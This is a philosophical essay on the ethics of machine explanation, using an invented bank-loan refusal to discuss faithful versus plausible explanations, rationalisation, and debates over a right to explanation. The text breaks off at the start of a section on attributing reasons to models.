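# Whose reasons an AI should report, and to whom: the ethics of machine explanation

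## What an explanation is and who takes part in it

Machine explanation is the practice of telling people why an AI system produced the output it did. Computer scientists call this field explainable AI, or XAI. Philosophers and lawyers came to it with older questions about what a reason is and what an institution owes the people it makes decisions about. The ethical difficulty is that an explanation can satisfy someone without informing them, and they often have no way to tell whether it has informed them.

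Take an invented case. A woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank has bought a credit-scoring model from a software company, and the model turns the entries on her form and in her credit file into a score. The score falls below the bank's cut-off, a clerk looks at his screen and confirms the refusal, and the applicant asks why. Whether she has a right to an answer is a separate matter. If the bank does answer, it could give her any of these:

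- The model's arithmetic: which entries went in, how far each one moved the score, and where the total ended up.
- The designers' purpose: the software company built the model to pick out people who are likely to miss repayments.
- The bank's lending policy: the bank lends to nobody below the cut-off, which its board chose in order to limit losses.
- The clerk's judgement: he read the file and saw no grounds for an exception.
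- A fluent paragraph: a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, composes a courteous letter about her income and her outgoings.

The first four could all be true, because they answer different questions. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) separates teleological explanations, which cite a purpose or goal, from mechanistic ones, which cite what came before the effect (the car stopped because it ran out of gas). It also lists a kind that hardly explains anything, such as "the car stopped because it ground to a halt." A bank that writes "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" is giving nearly the same kind of explanation.

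### The parties

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask who is supposed to interpret it. They set out six roles and applied them to cases including a loan application. In plainer terms, the software company is the developer, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The clerk who works the system directly is the operator, and the applicant is the decision subject. A regulator or ombudsman who investigates is an auditor. Past borrowers whose records were used to train the model also have a stake, though they may never learn of it.

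Tomsett and colleagues also include a role for whoever makes the decision, which is hard to assign in the loan case. They give it to the lender's senior staff, arguing that customer-facing employees merely pass on a result that business rules have already fixed. The clerk's "judgement" explains very little if that is all he did, but it explains more if he could have overruled the score. Tomsett and colleagues report a similar disagreement among themselves about a medical example, in which either the doctor or the patient could count as the one who decides.

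*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) instead divides the parties into four groups (developers, validators, operators and subjects) and notes that one person may belong to several. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) keeps the six roles and the loan example, and predicts that auditors will become more prominent as data protection law develops.

Two further terms apply to all of these. The explanation provider is the person or organisation responsible for an explanation, even if software writes it, and the explainee is the person who receives it. In the loan case, the bank is the provider and the applicant is an explainee. The clerk is also an explainee when his screen shows him the main factors behind a score, and so is an auditor who asks the bank to explain a thousand refusals.

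The provider and the explainee may want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast cooperative settings, such as a company developing a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, with adversarial ones. Their standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The applicant may want to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank can anticipate this, so it has little incentive to reveal how the system works and some incentive to offer an account that nobody can challenge. Tomsett and colleagues add a less cynical concern for the lender, that an applicant who understands the model well enough might game it.

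The bank's and the applicant's interests partly overlap, since neither gains from a loan that the applicant cannot repay. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the organisation using the system as one party because their interests usually align. But their interests can also conflict. For example, a software company may want to keep its model secret from the bank that has to defend the refusal.

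### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" covers several things that philosophers of action keep apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) has the example of a Chancellor, a finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity. That is a normative reason for it, a consideration that does count in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. This Chancellor is corrupt, however, and introduces the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company is her motivating reason: the consideration on which she acted, and which she took to favour the act. (Philosophers dispute whether people always see something in favour of what they do. Someone who attacks an uncooperative household appliance may not.)

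If the Chancellor is also greedy, her greed helps to explain what she did, but it isn't a point in the tax's favour, and she did not weigh it as one. It belongs in a causal explanation, which describes whatever produced an outcome, whether or not it counts in the outcome's favour.

In the loan case, the causal explanation runs from the entries in the applicant's file, through the weights the model puts on them, to the cut-off and the clerk's click. If a typing error in the file lowered her score, the error is part of that explanation, although nobody would offer it as grounds for refusing a loan. Motivating reasons are easy to find among the people involved. The board thought that lending below the cut-off would lose money, and the clerk may have thought only that policy required him to confirm. The normative reason, if there is one, would be a fact such as that the applicant is unlikely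 to repay. If she is actually quite likely to repay, the obvious reason for refusing her is missing, even though the arithmetic was correct and everybody acted in good faith.

It is harder to say whether the model has motivating reasons of its own. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether explainable AI should be modeled on human motivating reasons or human explanatory reasons, and how a system that presumably lacks mental states could have reasons at all.

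The same distinctions separate explaining a decision, which means identifying what led to it, from justifying it, which means showing that it was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which is about reason-giving in law, treats explanation as one part of justification. The Chancellor's tax suggests a looser relation, because a sound public-health case can justify the tax even though it had nothing to do with why she acted. An audience can also understand exactly why Othello killed Desdemona without finding the killing justified. When the bank cites its lending policy, it is mostly justifying its decision. It tells the applicant why banks have cut-offs, but not what in her file put her below this one. She could learn that from the arithmetic, but it would not show whether anyone should lend on that basis. When she asked why, she may have wanted either an explanation or a justification,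 and the bank can give her the wrong one without saying anything false.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, while a plausible explanation convinces its audience. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized natural language processing researchers for conflating the two, and argued that an explanation can have one property without the other.

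Suppose the applicant's score fell mainly because she had recently moved house, and her income made almost no difference. The letter says that her income was low for the amount she wanted. She finds this easy to believe, but it isn't why her score fell. Now suppose the score fell because she filled in the form at three in the morning, and many night-time applicants in the training records had later missed payments. A letter that said so would be faithful, but she would probably take it for a mistake or a joke.

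Her income may really be too low for the loan by any sensible lender's standard. The letter about income would then give a good reason for refusing her but still misdescribe how the decision was made. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this point more generally for systems that work with images and text. An explanation can be convincing and objectively correct, yet unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

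People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, since people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the right answers, but the highlights would not reveal anything about how the system reached those answers. They worry about cases such as a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

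A fluent paragraph is especially likely to sound right without reflecting how the decision was made. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the explanations language models give of their own answers are plausible by default, because training on human text rewards human-sounding output. A program that wrote the bank's letters would presumably sound right even if nobody had connected it to the score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue" because the person receiving the explanation wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct. The bank could fairly reply that an explanation she cannot follow or will not believe does little for her understanding either.

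An explanation's target, meaning what it is supposed to be faithful to, also matters. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between a language model predicting a human choice, writing a sensible rationale for it, and explaining it. A program might correctly guess which refusals the clerk will confirm and write a believable reason for each one without tracking why he confirms them. Wang therefore wants people to specify the target before claiming to have explained a decision. The loan case has several targets, and an account can describe the model's computation exactly and still be wrong about the clerk's reasons.

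Faithfulness need not be all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and ask for a graded standard that would let researchers call a method faithful enough for a given use. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

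### Rationalisations, lies, mistakes and simplifications

A rationalisation is a plausible account of a decision that cites grounds which did not produce it. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes the human habit as rational action in reverse. A person acts, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, and those who believed they had picked Greece came to like Greece more.

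Cushman argues that inventing a reason after acting can also be useful. Instinct, habit and custom often contain good sense that nobody has put into words, and the invented reason can recover some of it. An infant who pulls back from a drop by instinct may conclude that heights are dangerous, which is true even though it is not why the infant pulled back.

The applicant's score fell because she recently moved, but the clerk might tell her that her income was too low. If he knows this is false and wants her to believe it, he is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. If the clerk misread his screen, he made an honest mistake, because he was trying to report what it showed and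 a second look would correct him.

But perhaps he never looked, and said "income" because banks typically refuse people for low income. Then he is rationalising, though he may believe what he says. This differs from the misreading because he started with the refusal and then found grounds to suit it. Rationalising and lying can overlap, since someone who knowingly recasts their conduct to look better is doing both.

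A simplification leaves things out without adding anything false. "It was mostly your recent move" is a fair report even though it omits dozens of entries that each shifted the score a little. But omission can also be used to deceive. Suppose a bank truthfully writes that it takes income into account, hoping the applicant will blame her income. The bank has not lied on the traditional definition. Philosophers call its statement a palter, which is a truthful statement meant to deceive.

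The definition of lying requires a speaker with beliefs and intentions. When software writes the letter, it is an open question whether the language model has any, but the bank's managers certainly do. A manager who knows the letters are false and sends them to be believed is lying, even though a machine wrote them. More likely, the manager has never checked the letters. He does not believe they are false, so he is not lying under the traditional definition. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, counts a statement as insincere if the speaker merely fails to believe it true, which makes it easier to fault the manager who never checked.

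Some writers on XAI use "rationalisation" more broadly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) applies "post-hoc rationalisation" to any explanation that comes from outside the decision process, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the critics' charge that post-hoc explanations in general are mere rationalisations. The narrower usage separates how an explanation is produced from whether it is faithful. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method computes after the output, and it may or may not be faithful. If such a method correctly identifies the recent move, its explanation is not a rationalisation in the narrower sense.

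The grounds anyone can report for a system's output also depend on knowledge representation, the form in which the system stores what it knows. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, describe a representation as a surrogate, a stand-in inside the reasoner for things outside it, and every stand-in omits something. They compare choosing a representation to putting on strong glasses that sharpen one part of the world and blur the rest. MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, stored rules linking symptoms to diseases, while INTERNIST, another, stored descriptions of typical diseases to match against the patient. Someone honestly explaining a diagnosis would therefore cite a rule for MYCIN and a resemblance to a typical disease for INTERNIST. The bank's model stores the applicant as a row of entries, one of which is her time at her current address.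 If she moved to look after her father, no entry records that. It may be the best reason anyone has for overlooking the move, but a faithful account of the model's arithmetic can't include it among the factors used in the calculation.

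## Who is owed an explanation, and why

The bank could also tell the applicant nothing. Statutes sometimes forbid this, but a statute can be missing or badly drafted, so we first need to ask whether the bank would wrong her by keeping quiet even where no law requires an explanation. If it would, we still need to specify what she is entitled to hear, because otherwise the bank could meet its obligation with a courteous letter from which she learns nothing.

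### The interest in speaking up for oneself

Much of the later debate responds to the argument in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest, try and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and inform decisions about whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

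Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as constraints on the discretion of people and institutions. Constraints burden whoever has to respect them, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions:

- It protects a morally weighty and widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, which she takes to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

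She therefore imagines a world without the right, asks what people in it could reasonably complain about, and works out what would address those complaints. Then she imagines a world with the right and considers the complaints there, including those of the decision-makers who would bear its burden.

She has in mind an interest in "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. One is representation, such as having some input into the rules. Another is agency, which concerns future decisions. Someone who wants a loan in two years, for example, needs to know what to do in the meantime. The last is accountability, which covers getting past mistakes and unfair decisions put right. Agency partly depends on accountability, because spending two years repairing a credit record is only worthwhile if the bank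 will probably apply its rules correctly, or can be made to when it doesn't.

People have this interest because they live under hierarchies, in which some people have the authority to set rules and apply them to others. Knowledge is also scattered, so the board does not know the applicants' circumstances and the applicants do not know the board's rules. Vredenburgh thinks a hierarchy owes explanations on this ground only if it is also non-voluntary, either because it exercises power that people can't avoid or because it hands out goods that they can't realistically do without. A criminal court exercises such power, and a bank may hand out such goods in a society where people need credit to buy a home or get an education.

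Vredenburgh ties self-advocacy in such institutions to legitimacy and fairness. Punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to avoid it by following the rules, which requires being able to find out what the rules are. Competition for scarce goods is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to work out how to qualify. Her right to explanation would apply to paper bureaucracies as well as algorithms, since they can be just as opaque.

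### What she could demand

The right to an explanation has to oblige the decision-maker to give one. If the applicant were merely free to ask, the bank could decide when to answer, and the right needs to limit that discretion.

Vredenburgh considers three kinds of explanation, which cite motivating reasons, causes or normative reasons. She argues for the last two, each tied to the institution's rules. A "rule-based normative explanation" states the relevant rules and the main reasons in their favour. People need this for representation and accountability. Her example is the US Federal Communications Commission, which in 2017 sought public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had simply asked whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, most people would have had no idea what to consider. They need to know the proposed rule and the purported reasons for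 it before they can judge those reasons. The reasons don't have to satisfy everybody, but they do have to give people something to deliberate about.

A "rule-based causal explanation" serves agency. It combines the rules with generalisations about what causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repayment, across the population. The applicant would learn what tends to help people repay and which of those things the bank's rules reward, but not what caused her own refusal. Vredenburgh sees an advantage in this, because it encourages applicants to become better at repaying rather than to improve on whatever proxy the model measures.

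Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough, because most people can't tell that a criterion is objectionable until they hear why the employer thinks it relevant. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. Each application had involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, although nobody had explained anything to either of them. Vredenburgh argues that someone in Kyle's position whose father was not a lawyer would probably have done nothing with the same evidence. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using it as a proxy for trustworthiness, and that the proxy is doubtful.

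The hardest problem in giving people the explanations they are owed is cost. Explanations have to be true, because false ones lead people to change their behaviour for nothing or to miss a mistake they could have challenged. They also have to be intelligible. A bank can produce a short, abstract explanation cheaply, but it may be useless to the customer who gets it. A detailed explanation written for that customer's circumstances might help, but would cost the bank too much to produce for everyone.

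In response, Vredenburgh asks for high-level descriptions of the rules and free expert help in using them. The complex model can keep making the predictions, while a simpler model that roughly matches its outputs supplies the rules to explain. She thinks general rules are often enough to catch individual errors. For example, an Australian government algorithm looked for welfare fraud by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly across fortnights. People with seasonal work received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, those people could see what had happened and correct it.

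Explaining the rule helps the loan applicant less when her file contains a typing error. To find the error, she also has to see the entries the bank applied the rule to.

The experts would be something like welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility, claimants got notices that read "failure to cooperate" and could no longer call anyone to find out which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as a test that keeps screening out people like Kyle Behm.

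How much explanation the bank owes depends on the stakes. If they are low, Vredenburgh's right does not apply. When a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out procedures too opaque for people to understand how to follow the rules. For high-stakes benefits she allows more abstract explanations, because fairness there only requires that people be equally well placed. A refused applicant would also need a more personal explanation if every bank used the same credit-scoring model than one who could try another bank with different criteria.

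I think the simpler model is the weakest part of the argument, and Vredenburgh partly concedes this. A rough version of the rules can create an illusion of understanding and give decision-makers more room to be unfair. By her own standard, an explanation has to be true to be useful, so the right to explanation is useful only to the extent that the stated rules match the model that produced the score.

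### Other reasons to explain

Seth Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by starting from power, which affects who can demand the explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) summarises his argument that automated decisions intensify existing relations of power, and that the people who authorise the use of power must be able to determine that officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar calls this a publicity requirement. It would hold even if every decision turned out well, because a benevolent ruler whom nobody can check still lacks democratic authority. On this view, the explanation is owed to the public at least as much as to the person refused. The argument fits a benefits agency more easily than a private bank, since citizens authorise the agency in a way they don't authorise the bank.

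Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on consent. When the applicant ticks a box that lets a company use her data, neither she nor the company can foresee everything an algorithm will later do with it. Kim and Routledge argue that her consent is an assurance of trust, under which the company fills in the gaps later, rather than a complete transaction. It therefore already includes a right to an explanation after the fact, and they reject the conclusion many people draw that informed consent is no longer possible. Their argument is strongest in dealings that people enter freely, where Vredenburgh's is weakest. It offers less to someone whom the police have scored without asking.

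A third family of arguments appeals to agency. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, holds that people need explanations in order to shape their lives according to their own goals. He also points out that a decision can be opaque because the institution says nothing, because the person lacks the expertise to follow what it says, or because the system is too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Only the first problem goes away when the institution explains itself. Someone who defends a right to explanation on grounds of agency can limit it to decisions that substantially affect what a person is able to do, which would include a refused mortgage but usually not a film recommendation.

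Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, apply the idea of agency to the clerk. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they argue that moral duties hold between people who could in principle swap places and who share reasons with each other. A business owner who demands a fair review of her loan application has to accept that the bank clerk could demand the same of her. A clerk who approves an opaque score cannot share reasons and can only cite the AI's output, so Brand and Nannini conclude that he is acting as the system's instrument. He therefore needs an explanation of the score before he can explain the decision to the applicant.

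In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that the wrong can occur even earlier, when the decision is made. Decision-makers have duties of consideration, which cover both what they find out about people and how they act on it, and using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. If that is right, a clear letter afterwards would not repair a decision that nobody had properly considered.

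### Is a reliable system enough?

The main opposing view is that people should care about getting decisions right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out several versions of this view and replies to them. Alex London argues that doctors often use treatments that work without knowing why they work. Choosing a less accurate diagnostic tool because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed and expose patients to unnecessary tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose if the system that recommended it is reliable.

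They mean more by reliability than a good test score. A system that assigns criminality scores to photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it did well on a technical test, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that the distribution of a model's outcomes across groups can reveal discrimination, so nobody needs to examine the model's inner workings to find it.

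Buijsman connects these arguments with what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. Criminal trials sometimes convict innocent people, but they can still be just if they reach the right verdict often enough. By the same reasoning, a bank could justify a refusal by showing that its model is usually right. London's argument is strongest when more explainable models are less accurate, but Buijsman notes that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

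In his main reply, he accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what matter. But in most high-stakes settings a person makes the decision after seeing the system's output, so the system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decision. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and earned extra money for each correct answer. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the output of an AI system that was 86% accurate got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for those who worked without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

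People can also trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker system and hurt those who had the stronger one.

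These results are strong evidence against the assumption that a better model leads to better decisions. They less clearly support giving explanations, because a hospital could instead train its staff differently or remove the human from the decision. Buijsman acknowledges that most studies find little or no benefit from showing people which features influenced a model's output or what would have changed it. He argues that the participants in these studies had not received a successful explanation, because they could not predict the model's behaviour any better afterwards. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it also means that the benefit of successful explanations is still mostly unproven.

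In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when they were given explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check. In another study, by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so when it started making mistakes.

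Buijsman's second argument is that explanations help people contest and correct bad decisions. An applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think that the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them. She can't argue against the bank's reasoning without knowing what it was. Developers also need to know why a system failed to be able to fix it. Sometimes they can guess from the pattern of errors, as when a Tesla slowed down because its software had classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, but many errors are subtler. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results even with these drawbacks, the outcome argument gives no reason to reject it. He proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the model that assisted them.

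Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, accept opaque models on different grounds. They argue that an effective explanation needs motivating reasons, which explanation algorithms cannot provide, while an effective justification needs only normative reasons. A justifiable model can therefore be trustworthy without being explainable. This argument is largely compatible with Vredenburgh's, since she also asks institutions for normative reasons and usually does not require motivating ones. They still differ over the applicant, because Vredenburgh asks what a refused person needs in order to do something about the refusal, while Babic and colleagues ask when people may trust a model.

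### Can anyone supply the explanation?

Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people can get them. She uses the idea of a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way. For a refused mortgage, the difference maker might be the lack of a long loan history. Knowing this is enough for an applicant who only wants to know what to change, but one who suspects unfairness also needs to know why loan history counts. A long history might be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might matter only because it goes along with being rich.

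This leads Taylor to three problems. First, it may be impossible to identify the difference makers in a very complex system, and an explanation that exists only in principle doesn't help an applicant. Second, people who want to evaluate a decision often want reasons, and asking an automated system for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Third, meeting the demand would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and police forces than anyone ever expected of actuaries and bank managers. The case for a right to an explanation would have to be strong enough to outweigh that burden.

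She recommends judging the decisions by their effects. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, even if no one can find out why it does so. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what is in the misogynist's mind.

Vredenburgh has a reasonable answer to the second problem, since her right is a claim against the bank, and the bank's board can have reasons. Taylor anticipates this and objects that companies often keep those reasons secret too. But she recognises that a company can give up secrecy, and a right is one way to make it do so. The first and third problems are harder to dismiss, although Vredenburgh would reply to the third that employers and administrative agencies already give reasons in many areas of law without going bankrupt. Taylor admits, though,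 that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect autonomy. Figures on approval rates might show the applicant that the bank treats people like her badly, but she would not learn from them what to do before she applies again.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, for most versions of the right, an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. One could reply that it is hard to count the mistakes that only an explanation would reveal when nobody has been explaining. Even so, Vredenburgh's own conditions require her to show that explanations protect people better than audits and appeals would.

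Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, challenge the interest in self-advocacy itself. An explanation that serves this interest has to be reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended environments, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go. For example, an editor choosing a first novel would probably pick worse books if she had to state her criteria in advance and prove that she had followed them. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a structural analogue in AI systems. Requiring what they call thick explanation would therefore make decisions systematically worse, so they conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to it.

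This is a serious objection to a general right, but how far it applies depends on how many decisions resemble the editor's. A bank can define repayment before it builds a model, even if it uses the model to find what predicts repayment. Vredenburgh also asks only for high-level rules, and accepts that these may reveal little about how individuals will fare where officials have a lot of discretion. Cordasco and Véliz still think that legality, fairness and trust can each justify a thick explanation, so an applicant who suspects discrimination might be entitled to one.

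### The double standard

A different objection is that people are also bad at explaining themselves. A human loan officer would explain his reasons to the applicant, but there is a good deal of evidence that such explanations can be wrong.

The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. In another study, students memorised pairs of words and later named a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say Tide, but they explained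 that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often infer their reasons from shared theories about what usually causes what, rather than observing their own thinking. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard a description of the situation tended to give the same explanations as the people in it. Such an explanation can still be correct if the theory happens to fit the case.

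Choice-blindness experiments asked people to explain choices they had not made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they gave reasons, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the woman they had rejected had. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. In a later experiment, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed statements on a questionnaire about moral principles. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

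A shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may still be reporting her motivating reason accurately, and be wrong only about why it felt softer. The choices in these experiments were also quick and mattered little to the people making them, whereas a loan officer has a file and a written policy in front of him and can make notes as he goes. The experiments show that his sincerity is poor evidence that his account is true, though not that the account is false.

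In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan cite evidence that human decisions are opaque too, and argue that algorithms should have to meet roughly the same standard of explanation as people. When a judge explains a sentence, people accept reasons in terms of what she believed and was trying to achieve, without asking what her neurons were doing, although such reasons can omit biases that affected her. Critics of algorithms often ask for much more, including details of a system's inner workings that may be unattainable. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should also be given at the level of practical reasoning. Karlan and Kugelberg raise a related complaint, that defenders of the right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas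 of policy without a good reason.

Vredenburgh can avoid the charge of a double standard by applying her right to explanation to human bureaucracies as well. Others defend the double standard. Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh want automated systems to be more transparent than people. One practical reason is that a single model can repeat the same hidden fault in every branch of a bank. Another is that the bank can change one entry in an applicant's file and run the model again, which nobody can do with a loan officer who has already seen the file. Vredenburgh adds that some explanations of algorithms are cheap to produce, which makes it harder for a bank to object to giving them.

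The best reply is that institutions have never relied on human sincerity alone. They make officials put their reasons in writing, and let other people examine those reasons and appeal. US discrimination law uses statistical patterns partly because an employer's motives are hard to discover. Buijsman argues that an explanation from someone with imperfect self-knowledge can still be useful, since others can judge whether the stated reasons support the decision. Giving reasons therefore helps people test a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the stated reasons are the ones behind it. An official who reached a decision on other grounds can pass the test by producing a good reason. So the evidence about people supports checking human explanations more, and doesn't justify accepting a machine's on trust.

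### Who needs what

Who is owed an explanation depends on why it is owed. Self-advocacy supports a claim by the person whose loan or benefit is at stake, publicity supports a claim by citizens, and reciprocity supports a claim by the clerk. In medicine, both the doctor who uses a diagnostic system and the patient who lives with the result may need an explanation. Buijsman cites Berman Chan's view that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain their diagnoses and recommendations.

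In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose giving the public an alternative to explanations of single outputs. They worry that after-the-fact explanations, particularly counterfactual ones, simplify a model and may mislead people about its normative features. A deployer following their approach would publish what the system is for, how its designers turned that goal into something a machine can compute, and how well it performs. Buijsman thinks this could help people object to a system as a whole but would leave individual decisions hard to challenge.

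Giving each recipient a different document resolves many of the conflicts between them, but not the conflict over accuracy. A hospital has to choose which tool to use, and the most accurate one, which would benefit a patient, may be one that the patient's doctor cannot check. The table applies the arguments above to the main recipients.

| Recipient | What they must be able to do | What they need to know | Where claims conflict |
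|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject, such as the loan applicant | Correct errors, contest unfair treatment and plan the next application | The rule and the reasons for it, the entries in her file, and what generally helps people qualify | Details that help her contest a refusal may help other applicants game the score |
| Operator or clinician | Decide whether to follow or overrule an output, and give reasons for that decision | What supports this output, in a form they can check quickly, and where the system tends to fail | A tool that the clinician can check may be less accurate, at the patient's expense |
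| Patient | Choose or refuse treatment in light of her own values | The diagnosis and its grounds, the options and their risks, and how far the doctor relied on the system | Time spent explaining one patient's case leaves the clinician less time for others |
| Auditor | Find errors and unfair patterns across many decisions | Records of decisions, error rates by group, and access for testing | Past borrowers have a claim to privacy, and the developer wants to protect trade secrets |
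| Public | Judge whether the institution should use the system and has the authority to do so | The system's purpose, rules and performance, and how people can appeal | Publishing a revealing case may expose the person it concerns |

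## Whose reasons count: the model's, its designers' or the institution's

If the bank writes to the applicant that "the system considered your recent move a risk", it attributes the reason to the model. It could instead attribute the reason to the software company, whose engineers included time at an address as an input, to the board that set the cut-off, or to the clerk. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence about what a system "considered" can be true, though people casually say such things.

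### The case for giving the model reasons

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends sentences of this kind. He starts from the way people usually explain each other's actions, by citing a belief and a desire. For example, a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to help him reform. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for interpreting a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His favourite example is a chess computer. Its opponent could try to predict its next move from the flow of electrons in its circuits, or from its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then rank its legal moves from best to worst.

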